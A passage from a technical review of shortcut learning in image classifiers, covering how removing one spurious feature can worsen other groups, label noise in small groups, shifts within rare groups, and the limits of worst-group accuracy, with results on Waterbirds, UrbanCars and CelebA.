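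*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) repeated the test with Just Train Twice. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 20.0% with ERM to 71.2%, and the gap for unusual backgrounds closed. But the gap for unusual objects widened to 16.4 points, which worst-group accuracy alone would not have shown.

Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which each feature counts as a weighted vote. The classifier is right if the votes for the correct class outweigh those against it. Suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. The table shows the total for the correct class before and after training makes the background uninformative.

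| Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues match | 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Unusual background | 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Unusual object | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both unusual | 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The lowest total has improved from −3.5 to −0.5, but the classifier now misclassifies pictures with an unusual object, which it used to get right only because the background outweighed the misleading object. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy but can make individual groups worse. The classifier gets every group right once the core feature's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts, so removing them all may not be necessary.

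The same pattern appeared in photographs. Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds as a second shortcut alongside the background, then trained on edited pictures in which one or both shortcuts were random. Making the background random lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Making the watermark random lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks, and 98.2% with both.

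With more shortcuts, the rarest groups become too small to reweight. In another of Alavi's tests, each of four artificial marks matched the class in 95% of 8,000 cat and dog pictures. The expected number of pictures in which all four marks were misleading was only 0.05. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4%, last-layer retraining 43.6% and Just Train Twice 0.2%, all with some access to group labels. Training on pictures in which all four marks were random gave 70.9%.

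With Alavi's method MD-PEEL, finding the right shortcut was of little use when the editing program could not change it reliably. The method has language and vision models propose shortcuts from the classifier's mistakes, then edits pictures to test whether each one affects the predictions. It correctly named both shortcuts in UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy there reached 94.1% when the method could choose among the benchmark's own exact edits, but only 72.0% with edits from an image generator. On CelebA, where only generated edits were available, it scored 42.8%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits.

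Even the most studied datasets can contain unknown shortcuts. Li and colleagues discovered that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark naming a carton factory or its contact person. When they added a similar watermark to the test pictures, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known shortcuts can push a model towards unknown ones, and that tests limited to the known shortcuts would miss this.

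### Mislabelled examples that look rare

A network that relies on a shortcut handles rare and mislabelled examples in much the same way, because the label contradicts its prediction in both cases. Tsirigotis and colleagues note that Learning from Failure trains its biased network with a loss originally designed to resist wrong labels. That loss gives less weight to examples whose labels look wrong, and Learning from Failure then gives those examples more weight when training its second network.

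A few wrong class labels are enough to contaminate a small group. If 1% of the labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong, about 35 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird". The group labelled as waterbirds on land would then contain those 35 and about 55 real waterbirds, so nearly 40% of it would be mislabelled. With 2% wrong labels, the mislabelled birds would be the majority. True background labels wouldn't help, because the errors are in the class labels.

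Wrong class labels do more damage than wrong background labels. A landbird labelled as a waterbird trains the network to give the wrong answer, while a wrong background label only adds an ordinary, correctly classified picture to the rare group.

Alavi tested how wrong labels interact with shortcuts by pasting a bird of the other class into some training pictures and keeping the original label. When the background was random but the watermark still predicted the label, altering 5% of the pictures this way lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The watermark usually matched the wrong label while the bird did not, so the network learned to rely on the watermark. Training tolerated more wrong labels when both the background and the watermark were random.

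Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that three landbird species are mislabelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset. Correcting the labels raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. This gain is larger than the differences between many of the methods compared on the dataset.

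### Changes inside a rare group

Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that the kinds of examples within each group stay the same. This is risky for small groups, because a few dozen pictures may not represent all the forms a group can take. Jo and colleagues tested this assumption by using different kinds of rare-group members in training and testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test.

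| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| DFR, refitted on training data | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| Method of Jo and colleagues | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

Group DRO lost almost 30 points on CelebA. Its apparent improvement on Waterbirds comes from mislabelled species in the original data. After the change, it scored 2.4 points below the 94.1% it reaches with corrected labels.

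Jo and colleagues extend group DRO so that it also prepares for changes within each group. At each training step, their method shifts an example's features in the direction that raises its loss, by up to a fixed distance, and trains the network on the shifted features. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\beta}\ \sum_g \beta_g\, \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\ \max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell\big(\theta; z', y\big)\right]$$

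Here *z*(*x*) and *z′* are the example's original and shifted features, β_*g* is the weight of group *g*, *n_g* is the group's size, and ε is a setting. The allowed distance shrinks as the group grows, so in Waterbirds the features of the 56 waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as those of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

The method reduced the loss on CelebA, but only to 18 points. All the methods that Jo and colleagues tested on the changed datasets used true group labels, so poor group inference did not cause the damage. Even a method that inferred the groups perfectly could suffer it, and a search for failures could not identify men with glasses as a group if the data included no such men.

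### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Yang and colleagues found that worst-case precision tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises, and the loss can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the groups are the sick and the healthy. One classifier detects 60 of the sick patients and raises 40 false alarms. After retraining with more weight on its mistakes, it detects 85 and raises 170 false alarms. Worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 81%, but precision, the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, falls from 60% to 33%. Lowering the original classifier's decision threshold might have had a similar effect without retraining, so a developer should compare the two methods before crediting the inferred groups with the gain.

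The lowest measured group accuracy also tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even if the classifier is equally good on every group. For example, if its true accuracy is 90% on every group and the test set has 100 examples of each, the lowest measured accuracy will tend to be further below 90% with 20 groups than with two.

| Number of groups | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 86.9% |
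| 16 | 84.4% |
| 400 | 80.2% |

Worst-group accuracy will therefore fall as a developer keeps adding discovered slices to the list, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Comparing two classifiers on the same list avoids most of this problem, but it remains when comparing results across datasets with different numbers of groups.

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, created datasets with 400 groups each by redrawing pictures from 20 classes in 20 visual styles. The ranking of the training methods changed as the number of groups grew, so a method that performs best on the four groups of Waterbirds may not do so on a dataset with more groups. They propose choosing settings by accuracy on the *M* worst groups instead of the single worst one, and report that this raised final worst-group accuracy when there were many groups.
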